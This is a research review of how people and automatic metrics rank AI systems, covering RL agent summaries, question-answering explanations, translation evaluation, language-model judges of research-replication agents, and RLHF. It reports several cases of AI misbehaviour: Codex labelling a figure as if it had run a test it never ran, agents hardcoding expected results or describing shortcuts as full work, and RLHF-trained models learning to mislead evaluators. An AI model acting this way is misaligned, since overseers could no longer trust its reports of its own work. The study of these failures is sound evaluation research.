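| Maps against no maps, random clips | 0.062 | 0.965 |
| Maps against no maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 0.307 | 0.514 |

The choice of clips clearly affected how well people understood the agents' goals. The evidence that it helped them choose the better agent is weaker, because only one of the four tests is significant and correcting for four tests would raise its p-value to 0.056. Saliency maps had no significant effect on either task, although they may have helped people who saw random clips choose the better agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022)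 treats the maps as inadequate and instead combines summaries with reward decomposition, the technique used for the reward bars in the tank experiment.

Huber and colleagues also had to change the importance formula. The trained agents hardly ever used some of the Atari game's nine joystick actions, so the lowest Q-value was often meaningless. The researchers subtracted the second-highest Q-value from the highest instead. In the dangerous situation above, this gives 700 − 420 = 280. But "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect in this game. If the agent valued them at 700 and 698, the importance would be only 2 and the program would probably leave the moment out, so even a small change to the formula can change which evidence people see.

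### How critical moments can reverse the order

Clips of critical moments show how an agent copes with high-stakes situations but not how often they arise, so the worse of two agents can look better.

Suppose two delivery robots each make 1,000 decisions, of which 990 are ordinary and ten are critical, such as when to cross a busy road. An ordinary mistake delays the robot by one minute and a critical mistake delays it by ten. Robot A makes mistakes in 1% of ordinary decisions and 40% of critical ones. Robot B makes mistakes in 10% of both.

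| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 990 ordinary decisions | 9.9 | 99 |
| Mistakes in 10 critical decisions | 4 | 1 |
| Total delay | about 50 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Average number of mistakes in five critical clips | 2 | 0.5 |

Robot A is better overall, with less than half the delay of Robot B. But suppose someone watches five critical clips of each robot and picks the one with fewer mistakes, tossing a coin if they are tied. They will choose Robot B about 86% of the time. If the five clips were instead drawn at random from all 1,000 decisions, the same person would choose Robot A about 67% of the time. Most random clips show no mistakes, so they are not very informative here, but they don't bias the choice towards the wrong robot.

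The critical clips would indicate the better robot only if a critical mistake did at least 30 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That may well be true if the mistake is a crash, in which case a buyer should study rare dangers. Viewers can't tell from the clips alone whether this condition holds. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also state how likely each situation is, so that people don't give single events too much or too little weight.

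Their own experiments don't show such a reversal, but a later study may show one. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, asked people which of two agents was safer when an attacker interfered with both. Only one had a safety mechanism. The researchers tested three such mechanisms with three kinds of explanation, using 30 people for each combination. Some participants saw the agents' estimates of reward and risk at their riskiest moments, while others saw a diagram of the whole policy.

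| People who chose the safer agent | Riskiest moments | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL mechanism | 40% | 83% |
| RRL-MF mechanism | 93% | 90% |
| SQRL mechanism | 77% | 80% |

With the first mechanism, people who saw only the riskiest moments did slightly worse than chance. Seeing a protected agent only in its riskiest moments may have made it look unsafe. But this effect did not appear with the other two mechanisms, and the two displays differed in format as well as in the moments they covered. All participants had also watched videos in which the agent failed under attack without protection and succeeded with it, so the explanations were not their only evidence.

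### Showing where two agents disagree

If HIGHLIGHTS summarised each of two driving agents with five moments of braking for a pedestrian, the summaries would look almost the same even if one agent was much worse at changing lanes. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, attribute this problem to existing methods summarising each agent separately. Their method, DISAGREEMENTS, builds the summary from situations in which the two agents would choose different actions.

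This removes one source of unfairness, because both agents face the same situation and viewers can compare their choices directly. It doesn't settle which disagreements viewers should see. If the two robots faced the same 1,000 decisions and made their mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be wrong in about 111 decisions. Robot A would be right in 89% of these, so a random sample would usually favour the better robot. But only about four of the 111 would be critical decisions, and Robot B would be right in 86% of those. A program that showed only the highest-stakes disagreements would again make Robot B look better.

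A summary of disagreements also makes agents look more different than they are. Two agents that agree 99% of the time would appear to disagree constantly. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which agent is better, but a buyer might pay a lot more for a self-driving car that is only slightly better. The method also needs a separate summary for every pair of agents, so comparing six agents takes fifteen summaries, while HIGHLIGHTS needs only one per agent.

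Finding disagreements is easiest when agents choose from a short list of actions. Two robots that can steer at any angle will almost never choose exactly the same one. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) therefore proposes a measure of how far two agents' behaviour diverges, instead of checking whether their actions match.

### A written summary instead of clips

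A written summary can describe patterns across far more behaviour than people have time to watch. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 runs of an agent in a simple grid world, used a program to turn every observation and action into words, and asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo to summarise the agent's policy. Six graduate students who worked on this kind of agent checked the results. On average, the summaries covered 81% of the points the students had made themselves, and the students judged 82% of the summaries' points correct, counting partial matches as half.

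For the user study, the researchers trained two agents to find a key and unlock a door. One could see everything in front of it and succeeded in 93% of runs, while the other could see only a small area and succeeded in 77%. A third agent acted at random and never succeeded. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 192 after checks on attention and speed. Participants read a tutorial, passed a quiz, watched two minutes of one agent's behaviour, and rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video of that agent.

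The written summaries scored higher on every rating scale, and 75.5% of participants preferred them. Several participants said they had to work out the agent's strategy themselves from the video, whereas the text explained it.

For each of the three agents, the participants then got either a written summary or a HIGHLIGHTS video and had to pick the matching agent from three clips of about 20 seconds. Both groups did better than guessing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between them for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), but the text group was significantly more confident in its answers about the agent that could see only a small area (p = 0.0008).

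People strongly preferred the text, but the study found no clear sign that it helped them recognise the agents. The abstract's claim that written summaries "match or surpass" the videos goes beyond what these tests can support, because the results are compatible with a moderate advantage for either format. Participants had also seen both formats and a long video of one agent before the matching task, which could have hidden a real difference.

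Matching a summary to an agent is also a different task from judging how good the agent is. A written summary could make the second task too easy. The researchers gave the language model the agent's accumulated rewards, and the model's summary of the best agent mentioned almost maximal rewards. Researchers running a ranking study would have to remove a sentence like that, for the same reason that Amir and Amir hid the score.

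### When people choose what to watch

Participants in the ranking study chose which agents should play, but not which situations would come up. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search an agent's recorded behaviour for particular situations. In a highway simulation, users pick conditions from menus, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The software plays up to four matching clips, chosen at random. Laypeople could learn to do this. After about ten minutes of training with quizzes, 38 people answered test questions about such searches, and about 90% of them were right on four of the six questions.

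The researchers then gave 13 graduate students an agent with a hidden fault. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to hit other cars. Eight students could search for clips, while five could only page through 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. All 13 saw two videos of the fault, suggested what might have triggered it, and then used their software to test their ideas while thinking aloud. An exact answer earned three points and a partly correct one earned one. Before testing, students could also earn two points by listing the exact trigger among several possibilities.

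| | With search (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before testing | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after testing | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Exact final answers | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

Students who could search improved while watching fewer videos, and those who couldn't search got worse. Three of the five students with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips rejected the right trigger in favour of a vaguer one. But the groups were so small that if five exact answers were distributed at random among the 13 people, the group of eight would get at least four of them about 32% of the time. The scoring also exaggerates the decline in the group that couldn't search, because three of its members started with two points, which wasn't a possible score for a final answer.

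The students' comments suggest why searching might help. To test whether lane 2 matters, someone needs to see the car in the same position in other lanes. A fixed set of clips may not include that case, however long it is. One student said that even 100 more videos of the behaviour would not help, because "I need to refute". Students with search could look for a counterexample directly.

Searching for clips can also bias what the user sees. One student asked for clips that started in one lane and ended in another, to see whether the agent would fail on the way. The researcher had to explain that the software returns only clips that meet all the conditions, so a car that never reached the second lane would not appear. Amitai and colleagues give an example with the same problem, in which a user wants to judge how well an agent crosses the road in Frogger, a game about a frog dodging traffic.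 The user might ask for clips that start before the road and end on the far side, before the river. Most of those clips would show successful crossings, even if the agent usually died on the road.

If someone compared two agents this way, a bad one could look as good as a good one. The remedy is to select clips by how they start, regardless of how they end. But a careful agent may also get into fewer dangerous situations, so anyone comparing agents should count how often each situation occurs as well as watch what happens next.

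## Where human rankings and automatic metrics disagree: question answering and translation

For many AI systems, a program scores every output and a public leaderboard ranks the systems. The game studies used this kind of automatic ranking as the reference, even though two automatic measures disagreed about agents 4 and 5. Translations and explanations don't have a winner as games do, so in those fields researchers judge the metrics against human rankings. Those rankings also depend on the study protocol. The size of this effect is easiest to see in translation, because researchers have ranked the same systems in several ways.

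### Fifteen question-answering systems

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested the scores used to rank systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard. Each system receives a question and passages from ten Wikipedia articles, and returns an answer with the supporting sentences as its explanation. For example, a system asked for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi should pick one sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another that states the Kalahari's area.

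The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how much their answers and sentences overlap with those that human annotators chose. For the sentences, precision is the share of the system's choices that the annotators also chose, and recall is the share of the annotators' choices that the system found. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Joint-F1 multiplies answer precision by sentence precision, does the same for recall, and combines the two products.

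The researchers studied ten real systems and built five artificial ones. One of these returned exactly what the annotators had chosen. Another gave the right answers but attached every sentence from all ten articles. The other three had random answers, random sentences or both.

Seventy-five crowd workers in the United States judged the systems, five per system. Each participant saw 25 questions answered by a single system. After each question, they rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide that (utility), and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer (consistency). The researchers also recorded the time taken. At the end, participants rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required. Because no participant compared systems, the human ranking is based on the average ratings from separate groups of five.

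Most Kendall correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. The scores for answers did best. A factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, put them in the same group as people's ratings of correctness. It did not group Joint-F1 with any human rating. Schuff and colleagues cite similar results for other explanations. In a study by Clinciu and colleagues, the best of 11 automatic scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.39, while two kinds of human rating correlated with each other at 0.82.

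The table shows where seven of the 14 systems placed in each of three rankings. The researchers left out one real system, which had submitted only answers to the leaderboard. LocA is an automatic score for whether the answer appears inside the chosen sentences and not elsewhere.

| System | Place by joint-F1 | Place by LocA | Place by usability | Usability out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' answers and sentences | 1 | 1 | 9 | 83.3 |
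| FE2H on ALBERT | 2 | 3 | 1 | 97.5 |
| AMGN | 3 | 5 | 7 | 86.7 |
| S2G-large | 5 | 12 | 3 | 88.3 |
| HGN | 6 | 4 | 2 | 90.0 |
| Right answers, every sentence | 11 | 2 | 8 | 85.8 |
| Right answers, random sentences | 13 | 14 | 14 | 15.8 |

Schuff and colleagues write that human ratings and automatic metrics "disagree heavily", and cite the annotators' own solution, which came first by every automatic score but only ninth for usability. (They write eighth in the text, but their table shows ninth.) The ranks make the difference in usability look larger than it is. Five people rated each system on four questions with seven-point scales, for a maximum of 120 points. The annotators' solution got 100 and AMGN got 104, so they would have tied if one person had rated the annotators' solution one step higher on each question.

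For the nine real systems in these lists, the total ranking loss between the usability and joint-F1 orders is 12, while random orders average 26.7. Four of the nine systems tied on usability, and breaking the ties differently would reduce the loss to 8, so 12 overstates the disagreement. The two orders broadly agree about the real systems, as far as five raters per system can show.

The system that attached every sentence is a more convincing case of disagreement. It returned about 41 sentences per question, while the annotators had chosen about 2.4. Its precision was therefore around 6% and its joint-F1 only 0.12, which would suggest that it was almost worthless, yet people found it about as usable as the annotators' solution. Usability alone doesn't show the drawbacks of the extra text. People took 75 seconds per question instead of 41, and they rated the system lower for consistency (5.0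 out of 7 instead of 6.1).

Five raters per system is also too few when each person sees only one system, because a system rated by a strict group gets a lower score. If people's average utility ratings varied with a standard deviation of one point, the average for a group of five would have a standard error of 0.45, which is large given that nine of the ten real systems had averages between 5.6 and 6.3. The researchers checked by simulation that they had used enough questions, but this doesn't show that they had enough people.

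### One score or several

Schuff and colleagues also object to ranking explanations by any single score. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the system works. If someone replaces a system with another that reaches the same answers by a different process, but keeps the old explanations, those explanations are as plausible as before but no longer faithful. A score that mixes the two qualities can't show which one changed.

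Human ratings of helpfulness are also only a proxy for how much a system helps people. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two decision aids and trusted it more, but made better decisions with the other.

Another objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people target it. Over three years of submissions to the leaderboard, the correlation between joint-F1 and the human ratings fell from moderate to low or even negative. This is weak evidence that developers had learned to raise the score without improving the explanations, because each correlation covers a twelve-month window, and ten systems in three years leaves only three or four per window. The correlation would also fall if later systems had more similar scores, even if no one gamed the measure.

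The researchers propose ranking by Pareto fronts instead. A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Removing those systems and repeating the test gives the second front. This method avoids having to decide how much weight to give each measure, such as reading time relative to usability.

But leaving the measures unweighted can produce large ties. With six human measures, eight of the 15 systems shared first place, including the one that gave random answers with the right sentences. People judged its answers in 44 seconds on average and with less effort than usual, probably because they could easily see that the answers were wrong. It shared first place because no other system was both as fast and as easy to judge. Fronts can help a buyer discard systems that are worse in every way, but the buyer still has to decide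 what matters most to choose among the rest.

### Professional translators reorder the systems

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly campaign in which people and metrics score the same translation systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate systems from the 2020 campaign. The study covered ten sets of translations from English into German, three of them by human translators, and ten from Chinese into English, two of them by human translators.

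The professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They read each passage in the context of its document, marked at most five errors, and labelled each error by type and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a hopelessly garbled passage. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them judged each passage.

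The original WMT raters instead scored each passage from 0 to 100. For German, they were a mix of researchers and translators. For Chinese, they were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human translation rather than the Chinese source text.

The change of protocol moved some systems a long way. These are the seven machine systems for German.

| System | MQM error points | MQM order | WMT order |
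|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 2.02 | 1 | 2 |
| OPPO | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| eTranslation | 2.33 | 3 | 7 |
| Tencent | 2.35 | 4 | 4 |
| Huoshan | 2.45 | 5 | 5 |
| Online-B | 2.48 | 6 | 3 |
| Online-A | 2.99 | 7 | 6 |

Translation researchers often summarise such a comparison by system-level pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human reference. It works equally well for comparing two sets of human ratings. Seven systems make 21 pairs. With MQM as the reference, the WMT ratings reverse Tohoku and OPPO. They also put eTranslation below four systems that it should beat, and Online-B above Tencent and Huoshan. That makes seven mistakes:

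accuracy = (21 − 7) / 21 = 67%

Guessing would give a pairwise accuracy of 50% on average. Without ties, Kendall's correlation is twice the accuracy minus 1, which is 0.33 here. Pairwise accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so reversing eTranslation and Tencent, which are 0.02 points apart, lowers the WMT ratings' score as much as reversing eTranslation and Online-A, which are 0.66 apart.

Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of six professionals rate the translations on a seven-point scale. The published scores give each method's accuracy on machine systems. The last row shows the metrics' average correlation, converted into an accuracy.

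| Method | German, 21 pairs | Chinese, 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT ratings | 14 (67%) | 18 (64%) |
| Crowd workers, seven-point scale | 19 (90%) | 16 (57%) |
| Professionals, seven-point scale | 20 (95%) | 27, with one tie |
| Average automatic metric | 82% | 72% |

The average metric agreed with the professionals' error marks (MQM) more often than WMT's own human raters did. The metrics also agreed better with MQM than with the WMT ratings. For German, their average Kendall correlation was 0.64 with MQM and 0.44 with WMT. For Chinese, it was 0.44 with MQM and 0.31 with WMT. However, for Chinese, a group of older metrics that mostly count matching words or letters agreed better with the crowd workers (0.51) than with the professionals (0.34).

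Crowd workers using the seven-point scale did well on German, and clearly better than WMT's researchers and translators. This may be partly because the crowd workers rated every passage once, while WMT had fewer than one usable rating for every two passages and rated different documents for different systems. On Chinese, however, crowd workers did poorly under both protocols. The professionals ranked the systems in almost the same order with a simple scale as with detailed error marking, so their expertise seems to have mattered more for ranking systems than the rating method did.

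Adjustments that participants never see can also affect the ranking. WMT adjusts its scores for how strict each rater is. Without this adjustment, the ratings for Chinese would have ordered only nine of the 28 pairs as the professionals did, half as many as with it. In the MQM study, each professional judged all ten sets of translations for the same documents, so a strict rater was equally strict with every system. The five-person groups on the HotpotQA systems had no comparable control for differences in strictness.

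### When the best translation looks like the worst

The protocols disagreed most about human translations. Professionals ranked all of them above every machine system, but the WMT raters ranked one of the German ones last of ten. Its translators had paraphrased an existing translation as much as they could, and Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations because those are easier to check. The WMT crowd workers also ranked a human translation from Chinese last of the nine sets they rated.

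The metrics had a similar problem. When the researchers added human translations to the systems being ranked, the metrics' average correlation with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese. The metrics then agreed more closely with the WMT ratings than with the professionals' marks. A metric that compares wording with a single reference is likely to penalise a good translation that is worded differently. It may therefore rank ordinary systems well but place a much better one too low.

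This argument assumes that the professionals were right. The close agreement between two separate groups of them gives that some support, but both groups could share a professional's idea of what counts as an error. Freitag and colleagues also chose the penalty for a major error partly because it gave stable rankings. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also raises the issues of whether raters see whole documents and how translators produced the reference. Raters who see isolated sentences can't notice a mistake that only the surrounding text reveals.

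Results can also depend on whether people hear or read the translations. In a study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), crowd workers judged ten systems by listening to the translations or reading them. The two rankings were largely consistent, but listening sometimes revealed significant differences between systems.

### Starting from errors that an AI has marked

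Marking errors in full takes time and training. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a cheaper protocol. Raters highlight errors, label each as minor or major without naming its type, and then score the whole translation. This was 32% faster than MQM, and raters agreed more with each other and with their own earlier judgments. The final score also worked better than one calculated from the highlighted errors alone.

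In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave raters translations in which a program built on the language model GPT-4 had already marked likely errors. The raters could delete, change or add marks before they scored each translation. This is the nearest equivalent in translation to showing people explanations, but the marks come from an outside program, not from the system being judged. The researchers hired 21 professional translators to rate the output of 12 machine systems and one human translation, all from English into German.

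| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with the same rater's scores two months later | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The time per error fell by more than half, but mainly because there were more errors to divide the time by. Raters saved only about 10% on each passage. (The unaided figure of 71 seconds is also puzzling, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 errors is 129.)

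The ranking stabilised with fewer passages when AI marks were used. Zouhar and colleagues drew random subsets of the passages and checked how often each subset put a pair of systems in the same order as the full set. With 40 passages, the orders matched for 92.4% of pairs with AI marks and 90.3% without. They estimate that 2,000 assisted judgments are worth about 2,500 unassisted ones. However, this test measures only consistency, and a consistent ranking can still be wrong. The AI's marks scored 93.1% without any human involvement.

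People could likewise agree more because they all saw the same marks. Some independent evidence suggests that the assisted scores were also more accurate. For single passages, they matched an earlier set of professional MQM marks better than the unassisted scores did, but for ranking whole systems, the two protocols matched those marks about equally well.

To test whether raters simply accepted the AI's marks, the researchers planted nonsense in some translations and left it unmarked. Raters highlighted the nonsense 71% of the time with AI marks and 56% without, so the marks did not stop them from looking elsewhere. But they scored the damaged translation lower than the intact one only 76% of the time with AI marks, compared with 86% without.

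The raters also edited the AI's marks at a steady rate throughout the task. They became a little more sceptical after a planted error, accepting 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before one and 73% in the document just after. When the AI marked nothing in a passage, they added nothing 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI misses few errors, but it could also happen if raters trusted the AI too much.

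Lower scores distort a ranking only if they fall more for some systems than for others, which could happen if the AI marks errors less strictly in translations that resemble its own. Both the assisted raters and the marking program, which runs on GPT-4, ranked GPT-4's translations first. GPT-4 may have deserved first place, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias and suggest using two different models to mark errors. They also warn against using assisted ratings to evaluate metrics, because the ratings are already biased towards the metric that made the marks.

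### How well metrics did in 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compared metrics on about 20 translation systems for each language pair. The human ratings came from the campaign described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025), and most used error span annotation. The table gives average pairwise accuracy over the 14 language pairs that had a human reference translation.

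| Metric | What it does | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | A general language model rates each translation | 84.9% |
| Claude 4 | A general language model rates each translation | 83.9% |
| BLEU | Counts word sequences shared with the reference | 76.7% |
| COMET-22 | A neural network trained on earlier human ratings | 70.1% |
| Sentinel-cand | A network that sees only the translation | 57.3% |
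| Sentinel-src | A network that sees only the original text | 47.6% |

Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so GPT-4.1 would put about 29 pairs in the wrong order and BLEU about 44. Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the human ratings, because the comparison relies on one set of them.

Ordering systems is easier than judging single translations because scoring errors can cancel out across many translations. On a similar measure that compares translations of the same passage and also counts ties, GPT-4.1 scored 0.489. This was lower than chrF (0.554), which simply counts matching letter sequences, and about the same as Sentinel-cand (0.494), which does not use the original text. A metric can therefore be good enough for choosing a system but not for choosing which of two translations to publish.

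Surprisingly, COMET-22 did worse than BLEU, which is two decades older. One likely reason is that developers now tune their systems to raise scores like COMET's. Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, using a version of pairwise accuracy that gives partial credit according to how certain each difference is. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, matching BLEU, which stayed at about 0.77. Removing systems also changes which comparisons remain, so tuning may not explain all of the rise. But this is much stronger evidence for Goodhart's law than the declining correlations on HotpotQA, because the researchers could compare metrics that developers target with metrics they mostly ignore.

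Some translation systems produce several candidates and keep the one that scores highest on an automatic metric. When the campaign's organisers released the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which used automatic metrics, they warned that it might favour such systems and said that the human ranking would replace it.

BLEU is limited by the quality of the reference translations. Its agreement with human raters was about 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor references than in those with good ones.

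### Failures that no metric was looking for

Some systems in 2025 translated into the wrong language or script. They wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, used Latin letters for Serbian, or produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. The automatic scores used to select systems for human evaluation did not reveal any of these errors.

Lavie and colleagues compared how well metrics and a second human rater could find catastrophic translations, meaning those that a first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The figures are F1 scores in percent, at each metric's best cut-off.

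| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 | 46 | 13 |
| Best metric for that language | 84 | 67 | 74 | 23 | 54 | 16 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 13 |

People did clearly better in the three languages where systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script. The best metric's 84% for Arabic is also less impressive than it looks. So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that a metric with no access to them reached 76%.

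In the other three languages, the second rater had no such advantage, and in Icelandic did worse than the best metric. In Russian, the second rater did no better than Sentinel-src. When raters disagree this much about which translations are terrible, one person's verdict on a single translation is very weak evidence of its quality. People's advantage is that they can notice a kind of failure the metric wasn't designed to detect.

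That advantage is expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable MQM ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese. At their rough cost of one dollar per passage with three raters, ranking 20 systems would cost about $6,000 for German and $25,000 for Chinese. A development team can't spend that after every change to a system, but it can run a metric as often as it likes and get the same result each time.

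A small difference in metric scores may not be meaningful, even if it is repeatable. In the 2025 data, a gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems had an 80% chance of being statistically significant by BLEU scores, but a gap of 3.0 points was needed for 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. A team could reasonably use a metric it has not tuned for to rank systems with large gaps between them, and save its human raters for the close comparisons. Someone would still have to read a sample of every system's output, because a large lead on a metric doesn't guarantee that the translation is in the right language.

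## People ranking language-model agents

Professional translators needed less than a minute to judge a passage, but a language-model agent can work for an hour and then write a report on what it did. People who rank several such agents can't follow every step, so they rely partly on the reports. An agent may describe a shortcut in its report as if it were the full job.

### Twenty researchers and no answer key

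In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to rank agents that had tried to replicate experiments from research papers. Each agent received a paper with one results figure removed. It had an hour and a share of one GPU to redo the experiment, draw the figure, and write up its methods and results. Many of the original experiments were too large for these limits, so the agents often had to design a smaller version that still tested the paper's claim.

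The researchers compared three agents. Two were commercial coding agents, one running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the other, Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The third was Faraday, a much smaller model that Falck and colleagues had trained to plan experiments and delegate the programming to Codex.

The 20 participants had PhDs or were working towards them, and earned £150 per task plus bonuses. For each run, they could see the agent's instructions, figure, write-up, code and full transcript, but not which model had produced it. Before ranking the runs, they had to explain what the original figure showed and suggest a way to reproduce it. They then had to justify each run's rank by citing something specific, and describe how they had decided. These questions should make it harder to rank runs by appearance alone, but everyone answered them, so the study can't show whether they helped.

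The study has no reference ranking, so it can measure only how far people agree with each other and with an automatic judge. The participants' guide said there was "no answer key beyond the gold figure and the paper", where the gold figure is the original one. Comparing figures with the original isn't enough to rank the agents, because an agent can match its shape by writing the expected result into the code, and a small experiment run honestly may produce a figure that looks quite different.

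Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings in two rounds, and chose the tasks differently for each.

| | Comparing judges | Comparing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 76, from 19 people | 41, from 11 people |
| Runs in each ranking | 6 | 3 |
| Tasks | 10 | 29 |
| Source of the runs | Four from different stages of Faraday's training, one from Claude, one from Codex | One from each agent |
| How the researchers chose the tasks | Two automatic judges disagreed most | The main judge put Faraday far ahead |

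### A language model as judge

The main judge was also a language model. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) without seeing the original figure. Codex then had ten minutes to inspect a run and could execute the agent's code again. It scored the run from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to its method and scientific integrity. The run's score was the average of the five. The baseline judge used the same model with one general prompt for every task.

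The table gives the Kendall correlations from the first round, along with the number of pairs in the same order that each one implies.

| Comparison | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 | 12.5 |
| Baseline judge, run twice | 0.46 | 11.0 |
| Two researchers | 0.30 | 9.8 |
| Rubric judge and a researcher | 0.19 | 8.9 |
| Baseline judge and a researcher | 0.15 | 8.6 |
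| Guessing | 0 | 7.5 |

Two researchers agreed on only about two more pairs than they would have by guessing. The ten people who ranked game-playing agents agreed much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.55 between their rankings. Anyone can see who wins a game, but two replication attempts can have different strengths, and experts can reasonably disagree about which matter more.

Averaging a panel's rankings can give a consistent result even when individual researchers agree little. If the researchers broadly shared an order and differed from it only through independent errors, then under a standard statistical model, two panels that each averaged seven or eight rankings, about the number each task received, would have a correlation of roughly 0.66, the same as two runs of the rubric judge. Eight rankings of a single task cost £1,200 before bonuses. If the researchers instead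 have different ideas of what makes a good replication, averaging will produce a stable compromise that is not necessarily a correct order.

On the same assumptions, a judge that produced the shared order exactly would have a correlation of about 0.47 with each researcher. The rubric judge's correlation was only 0.19. Both judges would probably do better on ordinary tasks, because Falck and colleagues had picked the tasks on which the two disagreed most. When the judges put two runs in opposite orders, one of them must disagree with any given researcher.

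Researchers sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time when the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair, which is not significantly more than half (p = 0.109). This is weak support for the paper's claim that the judge "reliably captures human taste". The judge was more consistent than the researchers, but the published comparison favors the judge because it compares one judge's agreement with itself to the agreement between two different people. A fairer test would have the same researcher rank the same runs twice.

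In the second round, researchers ranked Faraday above Claude 80% of the time and above Codex 88% of the time. They put it first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. But in all these comparisons, the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both rivals. People usually agreed with the judge when it gave Faraday a large lead, but as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

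This gap matters because the paper's main result, that Faraday beats both rivals on 60% of tasks from fields it hadn't trained on, comes from the judge alone. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday to score well with that judge. In translation, a metric that developers target can stop tracking quality, and the same could happen here. The researchers hid the rubrics from Faraday, which makes individual criteria harder to target, but training would still reward any habit that raised the judge's scores on most tasks. The judge also runs on GPT-5.5, which powered one of the agents being compared and did Faraday's programming.

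People who inspect runs closely can find faults that aren't visible in the figure and write-up. In one task, the original figure showed whether a model trained on atomic forces at a low temperature still worked at a high one. Codex labelled its figure as if it had run this test, but Falck and colleagues found that its code had generated both sets of data in a single step with no temperature setting.

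They present such cases as evidence that Faraday is more rigorous, but the cases come from the tasks where its lead was largest. On average, the judge scored Faraday and Claude about equally on faithfulness to the paper's method and on scientific integrity. Faraday led mainly on the amount of experimental work, support for the paper's claim and resemblance to the original figure.

### When models train on human approval

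Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people will rate highly. If people approve of some wrong answers because they sound right, this process can reward the model for producing such answers.

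Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now well out of date. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), about fifteen minutes' reading, so evaluators could check only parts of them. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

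The researchers used 250 questions for each task and compared the same model before and after RLHF. They trained the question-answering model in two ways and measured each version separately. For programs, they replaced the usual ratings with a simple imitation of evaluators that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs that people approved | All judgments that were wrong |
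|---|---|---|
| Answers: predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Answers: predicted votes in a public arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs: passing two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

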